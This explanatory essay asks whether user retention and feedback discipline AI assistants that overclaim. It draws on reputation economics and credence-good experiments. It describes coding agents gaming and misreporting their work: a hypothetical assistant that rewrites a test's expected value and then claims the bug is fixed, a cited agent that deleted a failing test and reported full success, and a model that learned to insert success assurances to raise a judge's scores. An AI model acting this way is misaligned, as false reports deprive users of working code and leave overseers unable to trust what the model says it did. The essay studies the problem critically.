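# Whether repeat use and user feedback penalise AI assistants that overclaim or over-deliver

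## The argument that users keep AI assistants honest

AI assistants are programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude that answer questions and carry out tasks a user describes in ordinary language. Coding assistants, or coding agents, edit files and run commands on a programmer's machine, often with little supervision. When an assistant finishes a task, it tells the user what it did, and it may make the work sound better than it is. A common response to this concern is that market pressure will correct the problem, because users who get less than the assistant promised will leave or complain, and a developer who needs them to stay will have to make the product more honest. OpenAI uses a version of this reasoning when it decides what to measure.

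### A bug fix that fixed nothing

In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small online shop notices that orders with two 10% discount codes come out wrong. The second code should apply to the price left after the first, so a $100 item should cost $81, but the shop charges $80. She asks a coding assistant to fix the bug. Her code comes with tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the right answer. One test fails because the right answer is 81 and the code returns 80. The assistant changes the 81 in the test to 80, then reports that it has fixed the bug and that all tests pass.

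All tests do pass. The shop still charges $80.

On the same day, the owner sees a confident message, a row of green ticks and a list of changed files. The list includes the test file, which is not unusual. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 23% of commits (saved sets of changes) by coding agents add or modify test files, compared with 13% of other commits. In the trials of *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the task asked for new tests, and a screen for tampering found no case of an agent marking a test to be skipped. To catch the fault, the owner has to open the test file and ask why 81 became 80, or place an order with two codes and work out the price herself.

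She may instead find out a month later, when her accountant asks about the discounts. By then the assistant has made dozens of other changes and a contractor has worked on the checkout page, so she has to search the code's history to learn who is at fault. Or she may never find out, because orders with two codes are rare and a dollar is easy to miss. The altered test also now checks for the wrong price, so it will fail if a programmer later corrects the code.

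Similar cases have occurred in practice. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that failed several times to repair a test, deleted the test case, and then produced a "COMPLETED" report with a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose database lacked tables. The agent added code and asserted that the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent did not discover until the user objected that its routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run.

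The shop owner's case is a severe form of a fault that is common in milder forms, though how common depends on what one counts. Yang and colleagues drew 435 work reports from a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, staged small tasks that each offered a shortcut which looks finished, and compared what the agent changed with what it said. Most of his fourteen configurations never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done. The two results are compatible because the first study counts a long report with a single unsupported sentence, while the second counts only runs where the agent does both, and Parikh ran each scenario only three times.

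### Overclaim, over-delivery and under-delivery

An assistant *overclaims* when it states or implies that it did work it did not do, that incorrect work is correct, or that something is certain when it cannot be known to be. It *over-delivers* when it supplies more than the user asked for or needs, and the excess takes up the user's money, time or attention or exposes them to risk. It *under-delivers* when it supplies less than the user's problem requires.

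One response can over-deliver, under-deliver and overclaim. Suppose that besides altering the test, the assistant reorganised the checkout code and added a feature for seasonal sales. This is over-delivery, because the owner now has several hundred new lines to read or trust, and she may have paid for them by the word. The assistant also under-delivered, because the price is still wrong, and overclaimed by saying the bug was gone. The extra material makes these two faults harder to spot because such a long response looks thorough.

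An overclaim differs from an honest mistake in what evidence the assistant had when it made the claim. Passing tests are imperfect evidence even when nobody has altered them. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of one coding model and found that, where the agent had run the test files containing the hidden final checks and got a pass, 28% of its fixes still failed those checks. An agent that says "the tests I ran pass" is telling the truth in all of those runs, and if the fix turns out to be wrong, that is an honest mistake. Saying the bug is certainly gone is an overclaim even when the fix works, because passing tests don't justify that certainty.

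Researchers can make this distinction without knowing what the assistant "intended". Yang and colleagues compare each claim with the agent's own record of commands and results, and they treat a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it is broader or more certain than the record supports. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, labels deception, ordinary error and tool failure separately. In one of its examples, an agent reported "All tests passing" after leaving the faulty file unchanged, and the visible tests never touched the defect. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes a test so that it contradicts the written specification, which means an agent can pass only by departing from the specification. The shop owner has no such checks. When she sees a wrong price, she cannot tell whether the assistant made an honest mistake or covered something up.

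An overclaim, in the sense used here, concerns one piece of work for one user, who is often the only person able to check it. The definition also excludes marketing claims, which are about a product in general and which reviewers and rivals can contest in public. For example, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in the Lenny's Podcast episode *Nick Turley* that it was the smartest, most useful and fastest frontier model the company had launched.

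### How a user's displeasure reaches the developer

Users can penalise an assistant by not coming back or by saying that they are displeased.

*Return* is a user's decision to use the same assistant again. Developers measure it as retention, the share of users still active after a set period, such as a month. When a subscriber leaves, the developer loses her fee. Her departure also affects product decisions, chiefly through A/B tests, in which some users get a new version and the developer compares their behaviour with that of the rest. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between two responses side by side, and patterns of usage in these tests. A version that drives users away should therefore lose to one that keeps them, even if nobody explains why they left.

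*User feedback* is how users judge a response, expressed through a thumbs up or down, a rating, a choice between two answers, a written complaint or a reply in the chat. Staff can read it and act on it, and it can also be used directly in training. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and an update makes the model more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. The score, called the *reward signal*, usually combines several sources, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. One possible source is a *preference model*, a second model trained on people's past choices to predict which response they would prefer. It lets the developer score many responses without asking anyone. OpenAI also used thumbs up and down from ChatGPT users as a reward signal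 in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered its users.

### The four premises

For either route to make assistants more honest, four things have to hold:

1. Users notice the shortfall. The shop owner finds out that the price is still wrong.
2. They blame the assistant and act. She traces the fault to the altered test, and not to the contractor or to her own instructions, and she cancels, complains or presses the thumb.
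3. Their action reaches the developer as a signal that singles out overclaiming. The developer can tell her complaint about a false report from a complaint about speed or price.
4. The developer or the training process then removes the fault rather than hiding it. The next version leaves the test alone, or admits that it could not fix the bug. It does not alter tests in a way that is harder to see.

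If all the premises hold often enough, users *discipline* an assistant, meaning that overclaiming hurts it more than it helps and becomes rarer. The premises are claims about frequency, so a few users who miss or forgive overclaiming do not refute them. They are likely to hold more often for some kinds of work than for others. Users can see whether code runs, but much advice resembles what economists call a credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use.

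### The case for relying on users

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) is the clearest public statement of this view. The company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return within a day, a week or a month, and takes this as a sign that the product is "useful enough to come back to". It told users that its goals "are aligned with yours", since people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe long term.

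In March 2026, an interviewer in BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026) asked Turley to divide 100 points among the measures on his dashboard, such as user numbers, paying subscribers and engagement. He said he would put them all on long-term retention, although moments earlier he had said that there is no single thing to optimise for. If enough people come back in three months, he explained, "that means you're really solving their problems", and revenue follows. He had argued earlier, on Lenny's Podcast, that because OpenAI earns from subscriptions, it has no reason to hold people in the product and every reason to solve their problem.

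This argument has considerable merit, mainly because retention can be measured over a long period. A thumbs-up on the day of the false report shows only that the report pleased the shop owner, but three-month retention is measured after the owner has had time to discover the wrong price. Empty reassurance should therefore score badly at a company that judges its assistant by three-month retention.

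Users also do not need to be vigilant, because they use the same assistant repeatedly and one discovered overclaim can affect how they judge all its later work. Suppose that 37% of reports contain an unfaithful claim, as in Yang and colleagues' sample, and that a user checks one report in ten, at random, well enough to expose any such claim. She has a 68% chance of catching at least one after 30 reports, and about a 98% chance after 100. Real checks are less thorough and real overclaims are less evenly spread, but an assistant that often overclaims to a regular user still runs a serious risk of being caught.

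Users tend to be dissatisfied when they catch an assistant in a false report. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's running time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, against 18% in a random sample from other sessions. The figure was still 31% when the researchers excluded the message in which the user first objected. Users who lose time to a false report have a reason to try another assistant, and by March 2026 Claude and Google's Gemini were both competing for the same customers. Turley told BG2Pod that people will leave if the experience is not "truly awesome". As an example, he said OpenAI had released its ChatGPT agent slightly too early, before the models were good enough, and that in such cases users do not learn to trust the product and stop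 trying.

The number of users also helps. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time of that interview. If one in a thousand of them pressed thumbs-down once in a week, OpenAI would receive 900,000 negative ratings. Most would concern something other than honesty, but with that many ratings even a slight tendency to mark down false reports should be detectable, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Because everyone uses the same few models, when the most demanding users force a fix, it also reaches those who never check anything. Turley said that OpenAI had methodically addressed user feedback in recent model updates and that the effect was visible in retention.

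The argument is serious, and it is strongest for a heavy user of a coding assistant who runs the code. But OpenAI and Turley speak of usefulness, and getting from usefulness to honesty requires all four premises. In the month before her accountant calls, the shop owner counts as a satisfied customer who keeps returning. The figures on dissatisfaction come from cases that Yang and colleagues selected because a user had already challenged the agent, so they are evidence of how people react once they know about a problem, but not of how many never find out. OpenAI was also testing advertising by March 2026, which complicates the subscription incentive, although Turley says that advertisers will not influence the answers.

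Yang and colleagues cite earlier work by Tang and others in which inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the misbehaviour that developers complained about. This trend doesn't clearly support either side, since other faults may simply have declined faster. Yang and colleagues also mention a case that casts doubt on the premise that training removes a fault instead of hiding it. In a system named Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates an agent's surroundings learned to insert assurances of success into its output, which raised its scores from an automated judge without improving its accuracy.

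## How the risk of losing a customer can deter overclaiming

In the early 1980s, economists worked out when the risk of losing a customer is enough to keep a seller honest without courts or inspectors. Their theory gives a way to estimate how often the four premises have to hold.

### Why the seller needs something to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analyse experience goods, whose quality buyers learn only through use. They assume that nobody can enforce a promise of quality in court, and that managers want only to maximise wealth and do not value honesty for its own sake. A seller who has promised high quality can therefore deliver the cheapest version at the full price and keep the savings. By the next period every buyer knows, and none will trust that firm's promises again.

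In a perfectly competitive market, the threat of losing future sales does not deter cheating. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of making the high-quality good, so an honest seller earns no surplus on future sales and loses nothing by forfeiting them. Klein and Leffler conclude that a seller stays honest only if the price is far enough above recoverable costs for future profits to outweigh the one-time gain from cheating. They compare this margin to "protection money" that buyers pay. Spending on a brand also deters cheating, because a logo or an advertising campaign is worth little once the buyers have gone.

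Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also finds that high-quality goods must sell above cost, since sellers could otherwise profit by cutting quality "before buyers catch on". In his account, the margin also repays sellers for what they spent building a reputation.

If the theory applies to AI assistants, a user's threat to leave deters the developer only in proportion to the profit she brings. The developer loses a good deal of profit when a subscriber on a profitable plan leaves, but very little when it loses a free user whom it serves at a loss and who will never subscribe, although her departure still lowers the retention figures.

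The relationship also has to be open-ended. If both sides know which sale will be the last, the seller cheats on that one. Buyers foresee this and stop paying for quality in the last sale, which leaves the seller no reason to be honest in the one before, and so on back to the first. Klein and Leffler point out that this happens only if the final date is known, and that honesty can survive if buyers know only that firms close eventually. A developer that hopes to sell subscriptions for many years, long after it has retired the current model, has a fairly open-ended relationship with its customers.

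### The condition for honesty

The simple model below illustrates the trade-off. None of its values come from measurements of real assistants.

Suppose the developer earns a profit of *p* each time a user brings a task to an honest assistant, and *p* + *g* if the assistant overclaims. The extra gain *g* might be the computing cost saved when the assistant stops early, or the value of pleasing a user who would rather read "fixed" than "I could not fix this". The developer gives the next interaction a weight of *d* relative to the present one, where *d* is below 1 because later money is worth less and the user may have no further tasks. The penalty probability *q* is the chance that the user leaves because of a single overclaim.

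If the assistant is always honest, the relationship is worth

*p* + *dp* + *d*²*p* + … = *p*/(1 − *d*).

If it overclaims once and is honest from then on, the developer earns *p* + *g* now and keeps the user with probability 1 − *q*. The relationship is then worth

*p* + *g* + *d*(1 − *q*) × *p*/(1 − *d*).

The overclaim therefore gains *g* and, with probability *q*, forfeits future profits worth *dp*/(1 − *d*). Honesty pays if *g* is no larger than this expected loss. Dividing both sides by *p* gives

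*g*/*p* ≤ *dq*/(1 − *d*).

The same condition holds for an assistant that overclaims on every task.

With *d* = 0.9, a user's future business is worth nine times the profit on today's task. If every overclaim drove the user away (*q* = 1), overclaiming would be profitable only if the gain exceeded nine times the ordinary profit. With *q* = 0.1, the gain would need to exceed only 0.9 times the ordinary profit, and with *q* = 0.01, only 0.09 times.

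If the developer A/B tests an honest version against one that overclaims and keeps whichever earns more, the condition determines which version the developer keeps, even if nobody at the company does this calculation or intends to deceive anyone. The test does have to run long enough to count the users who leave late.

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), an earlier version of Shapiro's article, contains an equivalent result. The margin that keeps a seller honest equals the interest rate times the cost the seller would save by cutting quality. If buyers see the true quality only one time in ten, the margin has to be ten times as large.

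Shapiro suggests that the interest rate in his formula is perhaps best read as a measure of how often people buy, because the rate per period is low when purchases are close together. Here, frequent use means a high *d*. For a programmer with *d* = 0.99, the bound is 0.99 even when *q* is only 0.01, which is eleven times the bound for the user with *d* = 0.9. A heavy user can therefore deter overclaiming even if she rarely catches it, while someone who asks for help twice a year has almost no influence on it.

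Delay also weakens the penalty. If users always discover an overclaim and leave, but only after *n* tasks, Shapiro's treatment of delay gives a bound of *d*ⁿ/(1 − *d*ⁿ). With *d* = 0.9, a delay of ten tasks lowers the bound from 9 to 0.54, because the assistant can keep overclaiming in the meantime and the lost profits are further in the future. The shop owner who learns of the wrong price from her accountant is an example of this delay. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) concludes more generally that reputation can only work imperfectly, because it rewards quality with a lag.

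### Noticing, blaming and acting

The penalty probability is itself the product of three chances. Suppose that a user notices 30% of overclaims, that she blames the assistant for half of those she notices, and that she leaves in a fifth of the cases where she blames it. Then

*q* = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03,

and with *d* = 0.9 the bound is 0.27. None of the three chances is especially low, yet overclaiming pays as soon as it adds more than 27% to the ordinary profit.

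If users noticed every overclaim and nothing else changed, *q* would rise only to 0.1 and the bound only to 0.9, because half of the users would still blame something else and most of the rest would stay. They might stay because switching is a nuisance, or because they expect other assistants to be no better.

In practice the three chances are linked, because how a user discovers a fault affects whom she blames for it. The shop owner would blame the assistant at once if she saw the altered test, but might not if she heard about the price from her accountant.

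Even if a regular user catches a frequent overclaimer sooner or later, this deters overclaiming only if the discovery comes early enough, or does the assistant enough harm, to cancel what it gained before. At *q* = 0.03, an assistant that overclaims on every task has a 60% chance of losing the user within 30 tasks, but it collects the extra gain on each task until she leaves. The condition already takes this into account. A user who has caught one false report will probably check the next ones more carefully, so *q* would rise over time. The model leaves out this effect, which favours users.

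### When users also leave after honest work

So far the model assumes that an honest assistant never loses a user by mistake, but real users make mistakes. Rogerson (1980), in *Reputation and product quality*, allows for buyers who misjudge a product even after consuming it. The shop owner could blame the assistant for an error the contractor made, or leave because the assistant truthfully told her it could not fix the bug.

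Let *f* be the chance that the assistant loses the user after honest work. An honest relationship is then worth *p*/(1 − *d*(1 − *f*)), and an overclaim raises the chance of losing the user only by the difference between *q* and *f*. The condition becomes

*g*/*p* ≤ *d*(*q* − *f*)/(1 − *d*(1 − *f*)).

With *d* = 0.9, *q* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.05, the bound falls from 0.9 to about 0.31. Honesty now avoids only half of the assistant's expected loss of future business, because the other half would happen anyway. The relationship is also worth less, about 6.9 times *p* instead of 10 times *p*, because even an honest assistant will probably lose the user sooner.

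If *f* equals *q*, the bound is zero and any gain makes overclaiming worthwhile. If *f* is larger than *q*, users leave honest assistants more readily than dishonest ones, and their departures favour overclaiming. This could happen on hard tasks, where an honest assistant often has to admit failure and a dishonest one can report a success that few people check. Users who are quick to leave therefore make assistants more honest only if they leave more often after an overclaim than after an honest disappointment.

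### Pooling what users find

The most promising answer to low detection is that users can share what they notice. If 300 people use an assistant with the same fault, and each has a 1% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. That person can warn the others. Klein and Leffler assume the extreme case, in which every buyer knows about a cheat by the next period. They add that sharing information works better when a firm is large, because the friends and relatives a buyer talks to are then more likely to have bought from the same firm. In this respect, popular assistants should be easy to discipline.

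However, the 95% is only the chance that somebody notices. If half of those who notice blame the assistant, and a fifth of those who blame it write about it publicly, each user has a 0.1% chance of producing a report. The chance of getting at least one report from 300 users is then 26%, and about 3,000 users are needed to raise it to 95%.

Even so, pooling can raise the bound about fiftyfold. If each of the 300 users relied only on what she discovered herself, and a fifth of those who blamed the assistant left, *q* would be 0.001 and the bound 0.009. If instead any public report reached all 300 and persuaded a fifth of them to leave, *q* would be about 0.05 and the bound about 0.47.

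For this to work, the fault has to affect many users. Readers have no interest in one shop's wrong discount unless they recognise that it reflects the assistant's wider tendency to alter tests. The report also has to be credible. Other users cannot inspect the shop owner's code, and they may wonder whether she gave poor instructions or works for a rival company. Finally, readers have to act on the report, by leaving or by putting pressure on the developer.

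Pooling many users' chances of noticing a fault adds nothing if none of them can notice it. Buyers of credence goods have a similar problem, because they often can't tell even afterwards whether they got what they needed. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) found in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that letting sellers of such goods build a reputation had little effect on how well the market worked.

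### Markets in which buyers can see what they got

Laboratory evidence supports the theory for experience goods. Huck, Ruchala and Tyran (2007), in *Pricing and Trust*, recruited 288 people, mostly students, and placed them in markets of four buyers and four sellers who traded for 30 rounds. A buyer could take a plain item of known quality or trust a seller to supply a more valuable one, and the seller then chose whether to deliver high or low quality. In half of the markets the price was 55 points. At that price a seller earned 25 points by delivering high quality and 50 by delivering low quality, so cheating doubled the seller's profit. All participants could look up every seller's past choices.

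Letting buyers choose their seller made the most difference. With the price at 55 and sellers assigned at random, buyers trusted the seller 51% of the time, and 73% of the goods they received were of high quality. When buyers chose their own seller, these figures rose to 90% and 94%. In the second half of the game, quality in these markets was close to perfect until the final rounds.

In every version of the experiment, sellers stopped delivering high quality at the end, when a good reputation had no further use. They had been protecting future sales, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts, rather than becoming more honest. The collapse came much later than strict theory implies. Everyone knew from the start that there would be 30 rounds, so trust could have broken down in the first.

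In the same experiment, the share of high-quality goods fell from 94% to 80% when sellers in the markets with free choice could set their own prices. Competition drove prices down to about 45 points, so honest sellers earned only 15 points per sale while cheating still added 25, and *g*/*p* rose from 1 to about 1.7. Huck and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the smaller reward for quality and partly to the buyers, who bought from the cheapest seller in 85% of purchases and from the seller with the best record in only 58%. In *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods*, Huck, Lünser and Tyran likewise conclude that buyers give reputation too little attention when sellers compete on price. If users choose assistants mainly by price or speed, the same neglect of reputation may make assistants less honest.

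The evidence on pooling buyers' experiences is more mixed. In an earlier experiment that Huck and colleagues describe, it was enough for buyers to recognise sellers and remember how each had treated them, without access to every seller's full history. But Huck, Lünser and Tyran found in *Consumer Networks and Firm Reputation* that sellers had stronger incentives to build a reputation when buyers could exchange experiences with their neighbours, and that trust and efficiency rose as a result. Buyers in *Pricing and Trust* learned the quality of a good right after buying it, and when that happens, their memory alone can do much to deter sellers from treating them badly. Pooling probably matters more where a single user seldom discovers a fault.

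These markets made the first two premises true by design. The computer showed buyers what they had received and from whom, and buyers could switch sellers at no cost. A programmer who runs the assistant's code and checks the result is in a fairly similar position, unlike a user who accepts a summary of a long document.

### When buyers cannot trust the reports

In *Market Performance and Review System Informativeness*, Louis, Markopoulos and colleagues studied what happens when reviews of sellers are unreliable. Their 144 participants traded for 90 rounds in markets of three buyers and three sellers. Before each round, buyers saw prices and a good or bad review of each seller, but they could not recognise a seller from an earlier round. A computer generated each review from the quality the seller had chosen in the previous round, with a certain rate of error. Each market used one of four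 review systems for the first 45 rounds, and all markets used the accurate one for the rest.

| Reviews in rounds 1–45 | Bad review after low quality | Bad review after high quality | Share of possible gains from trade, rounds 1–45 | Share in rounds 46–90, with accurate reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 93% | 7% | 63% | 64% |
| Unreliable in both directions | 60% | 40% | 38% | 67% |
| Too many good reviews | 35% | 2.5% | 41% | 40% |
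| Too many bad reviews | 97.5% | 65% | 39% | 62% |

With accurate reviews, the markets realised 63% of the possible gains from trade according to the paper's table of results, or 67% according to its text. Under each of the other systems, they realised about 40%. Sellers offered high quality less often, and buyers more often chose a safe alternative outside the market.

The results fit the condition with false alarms, in which the difference between *q* and *f* matters more than *q* alone. Where there were too many bad reviews, sellers who cheated almost always received one, but so did most honest sellers. The gap between the rates for cheating and honest sellers was 87 percentage points with accurate reviews and 20 to 33 points in the other three systems, which all performed about equally badly.

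Once the reviews became accurate, the markets recovered, except those where buyers had seen 45 rounds of inflated praise. In these markets, the gains from trade stayed at 40%. Sellers now offered high quality 77% of the time, about as often as sellers in markets where reviews had always been accurate. But buyers still distrusted them and bought in only 46% of cases, compared with 81% in the markets with accurate reviews throughout, so honest sellers lost sales.

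This last result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because there were only six markets for each review system. The experiment also isolates how people respond to reviews and does not test whether real users write accurate ones. Users of an assistant can compare its public reputation with their own experience, which Louis and colleagues deliberately withheld from their buyers. Inflated praise may therefore do less lasting damage among people who use an assistant every day and can check its work.

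## Services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards

In Huck and colleagues' markets, buyers learned the quality of a good right after paying for it. Someone who asks an assistant to check a contract or secure a website may never learn how good the work was. Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge them. Clothes are a search good, because buyers can inspect them before paying, and wine is an experience good, because buyers have to drink it first. Phillip Nelson drew this distinction in 1970, and in 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which are hard to judge even after normal use.

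Dulleck and colleagues point out that economists use the term "credence good" for two situations. In the first, the buyer can see the result but cannot tell whether she needed what she bought. For example, a driver knows that her car runs again, but not whether it needed a new gearbox. In the second, the buyer knows what she wants but cannot tell whether she got it. Organic food and low-emission electricity are examples, because they look and work like the ordinary kind.

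Both situations arise with AI assistants. After the assistant reorganises her checkout code, the shop owner can see that the page still loads, but not whether the code needed reorganising. A programmer who pays for a particular model cannot tell from one answer whether that model wrote it.

The same task can also be an experience good for one user and a credence good for another. An owner who places a test order and sees $80 can tell that the price is wrong only if they know that the second discount applies to the reduced price. An assurance that the site has no security holes is a credence good for almost everybody, because a year without a break-in may only mean that nobody tried to break in.

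### Three kinds of fraud

A mechanic who knows what is wrong with a car can cheat its owner in three ways. He can do too little, so that she pays and the car still fails (*undertreatment*). He can replace more parts than necessary (*overtreatment*). Or he can do the right repair but bill for more, for instance by charging for a filter he never changed (*overcharging*).

Undertreatment corresponds to under-delivery by an assistant, and overtreatment to over-delivery. Overcharging corresponds to one kind of overclaim, in which the assistant claims work it did not do. An assistant that reports running tests it never ran makes the same kind of false claim as the mechanic did about the filter.

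However, the mechanic knows what the car needs and cheats for profit, whereas an assistant may misjudge the task. The fee goes to the developer, who rarely looks at individual tasks. The theory can still apply, since developers can unintentionally select a dishonest version through A/B tests.

The mechanic also bills for each repair, while many users of AI assistants pay a flat monthly fee. A false claim of extra work therefore does not raise their bill, but it may hide that the assistant did too little. Over-delivery takes up a subscriber's attention, exposes her to risk, and uses the developer's computing time. The three frauds do not cover every overclaim, because a mechanic's bill contains nothing like an assistant's claim to be certain.

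### The standard model in numbers

In the version that Dulleck and colleagues tested, the buyer's problem is large or small with equal probability, and only the seller can find out which. A major treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem. A minor treatment costs him 2 and solves only the small one. The buyer gains 10 if he solves her problem and nothing otherwise. He first posts a whole-number price for each treatment, and she then decides whether to let him treat the problem. If she declines, each of them gets 1.6.

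With no rules, a seller who cares only about money gives every buyer the minor treatment and charges the price of the major one. The minor treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 to the buyer on average. She will accept a price of 3, which leaves her 2, but not a price of 4, which leaves her 1. But at a price of 3 the seller earns 1, so he prefers the 1.6 he gets without a sale. The market collapses, even though an honest sale would have given the two an average gain of 6 to share.

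Now suppose the buyer can verify which treatment she received, so the seller has to charge that treatment's price. He will choose the treatment with the larger margin. If he posts prices of 6 and 8, he earns 4 on the minor treatment and 2 on the major one, so she expects the minor treatment whatever her problem is, and she stays away. If he posts 6 and 10, he earns 4 on either and has no reason to give the wrong one. She then pays 8 on average, has her problem solved and keeps 2. In theory, sellers therefore set equal margins to make their advice credible, and the market works perfectly.

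Under liability, the seller has to solve the problem but can charge either price. He uses the cheapest treatment that works and charges everyone for the major one. If the major treatment is priced at 8, he earns 4 on average and the buyer keeps 2. He overcharges every buyer with a small problem, but this only moves money from her to him, because he solves every problem and never uses the major treatment when a cheaper one would work.

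With no rules and posted prices of 6 and 8, a visit can end in six ways:

| Buyer's problem | Treatment | Price charged | What the buyer sees | Seller's profit | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Minor | 6 | Solved, paid 6 | 4 | Honest |
| Small | Minor | 8 | Solved, paid 8 | 6 | Overcharging |
| Small | Major | 8 | Solved, paid 8 | 2 | Overtreatment |
| Large | Major | 8 | Solved, paid 8 | 2 | Honest |
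| Large | Minor | 6 | Unsolved, paid 6 | 4 | Undertreatment |
| Large | Minor | 8 | Unsolved, paid 8 | 6 | Undertreatment, billed as major work |

A buyer who pays 8 and has her problem solved cannot tell from her own result whether the seller was honest, overcharged her or overtreated her. She can detect only undertreatment, and only when her problem was large, so a seller who gives everyone the minor treatment still satisfies the half of his customers whose problems are small.

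The shop owner is in a similar position. The wrong price is a result of undertreatment, and she can find it if she places the right order. The needless reorganisation of her code does not affect the price. If the assistant falsely claims to have tested the checkout page, she will find out only if the page has a fault that the tests would have caught.

Comparing margins also suggests which fault each way of charging encourages. A flat fee is like charging the same price for both treatments. If the seller charges 8 for either, the minor treatment earns 6 and the major one 2, so the seller gains by doing too little. A developer with subscribers likewise saves computing costs whenever the assistant stops early, provided subscribers stay. If users pay per unit of text, and each unit earns a margin, the developer gains when the assistant does too much. Dulleck and colleagues' participants responded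 to prices in this way. When buyers could verify the treatment, sellers who had posted 8 for both treatments, or 7 and 8, never overtreated, while those who had posted 4 and 8 did so 38% of the time.

### What 936 participants did

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play this game for 16 rounds, in groups of four sellers and four buyers. They switched four features on or off in every combination, which gave 16 versions. Two of the features were the rules just described, liability and verifiability. The third was reputation, where buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. The fourth was competition, where buyers saw all four sellers' prices and chose among them instead of meeting one at random.

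The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that each version achieved:

| Rule | No reputation, no competition | Reputation only | Competition only | Reputation and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Both | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability made by far the largest difference. Every version with liability reached at least 71% of the possible gains, while no version without it reached half. In the simplest markets, buyers traded in 82% of cases under liability, compared with 45% when there were no rules.

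Sellers under liability still overcharged in 75% of the cases where they could. *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) reports a similar result from a game where the seller names a price after the diagnosis and faces a heavy penalty if the treatment fails. About 60% of sellers who saw a mild problem called it serious. Buyers accepted roughly 80% of the high-priced offers, and on average they still gained from the trade. A duty to solve the problem therefore protects buyers from failed repairs but not from overcharging.

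Verifiability on its own achieved nothing, although in theory it should have worked as well as liability. Sellers rarely set the equal margins that would have made them credible. They most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which would split the gains evenly if the seller were honest but which reward undertreatment. Even sellers who set equal margins overtreated 40% of the time. Dulleck and colleagues suspect that some sellers dislike earning less than the buyer. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller who treats a small problem honestly earns 2 while the buyer gains 6. If he overtreats her, he still earns 2, but she also gains only 2. The simulations described below do not show verifiability working better with AI sellers, even though an assistant presumably does not mind earning less than the buyer.

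Competition lowered prices by about two points and brought in more buyers, but it did not make sellers more honest overall. When there were no rules, competing sellers undertreated 73% of buyers with large problems, compared with 53% where buyers met a seller at random. Buyers mostly looked at the price. In 68% of purchases in these competitive markets, they chose a seller with the lowest price for the major treatment, which in theory is the price every buyer will pay.

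The reputation results are the most relevant to AI assistants. In the markets with no rules and no competition, buyers who could recognise sellers traded more often, 63% of the time compared with 45%. But sellers undertreated them about as often, 56% of the time compared with 53%. As a result, sellers earned more, while buyers' average profit fell from 1.00 to 0.75, below the 1.6 they would have had by not trading. The fall was not statistically significant, but Dulleck and colleagues think reputation may make buyers too trusting.

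Reputation did reduce overcharging in these markets, from 88% to 62%, even though buyers cannot detect overcharging. The likely reason is that a buyer who pays the minor price for a solved problem knows that the seller could easily have charged her more. Sellers can therefore build trust with an occasional low bill while they continue to undertreat.

When buyers could also verify the treatment, reputation seemed to help more. Undertreatment fell from 60% to 38% when buyers could recognise sellers, and to 36% when they could also choose among them. Overtreatment rose from 5% to 12% and 19% in the same two conditions. Sellers shifted from undertreatment, which buyers could detect, to overtreatment, which they could not. A developer that responds to complaints about unfinished work by making its assistant do more on every task could produce a similar shift.

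Some of the experiment's results are encouraging for those who rely on users. In the markets without liability, reputation or competition, buyers who had been undertreated traded in 32% of the following rounds, compared with 57% for buyers whose last problem had been solved. About a quarter of sellers in the simplest markets also gave the appropriate treatment in all 16 rounds, though nothing forced them to. The market still performed badly because so many buyers had no bad experience to react to, and because a bad experience with one anonymous seller put buyers off all sellers.

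### Private histories and a known last round

Theory gave little reason to expect more from reputation in this experiment. Everyone knew that round 16 was the last, so by the backward reasoning described earlier, sellers had no future business to protect in any round. Buyers also knew only their own history with a seller, so cheating one buyer did not hurt the seller's reputation with the other three.

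Unlike the sellers in this experiment, an AI assistant has public reviews and no announced last day. If these two differences explain the result, the experiment is weak evidence about assistants. But reputation worked well in Huck and colleagues' markets despite a known end, and private memory was enough in their earlier experiment. The two games are also similar. If every buyer had the large problem, Dulleck and colleagues' market without rules would be the experience-good market of Huck, Lünser and Tyran. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the results differ because buyers in the experience-good market always detect cheating, whereas buyers in their own market often cannot.

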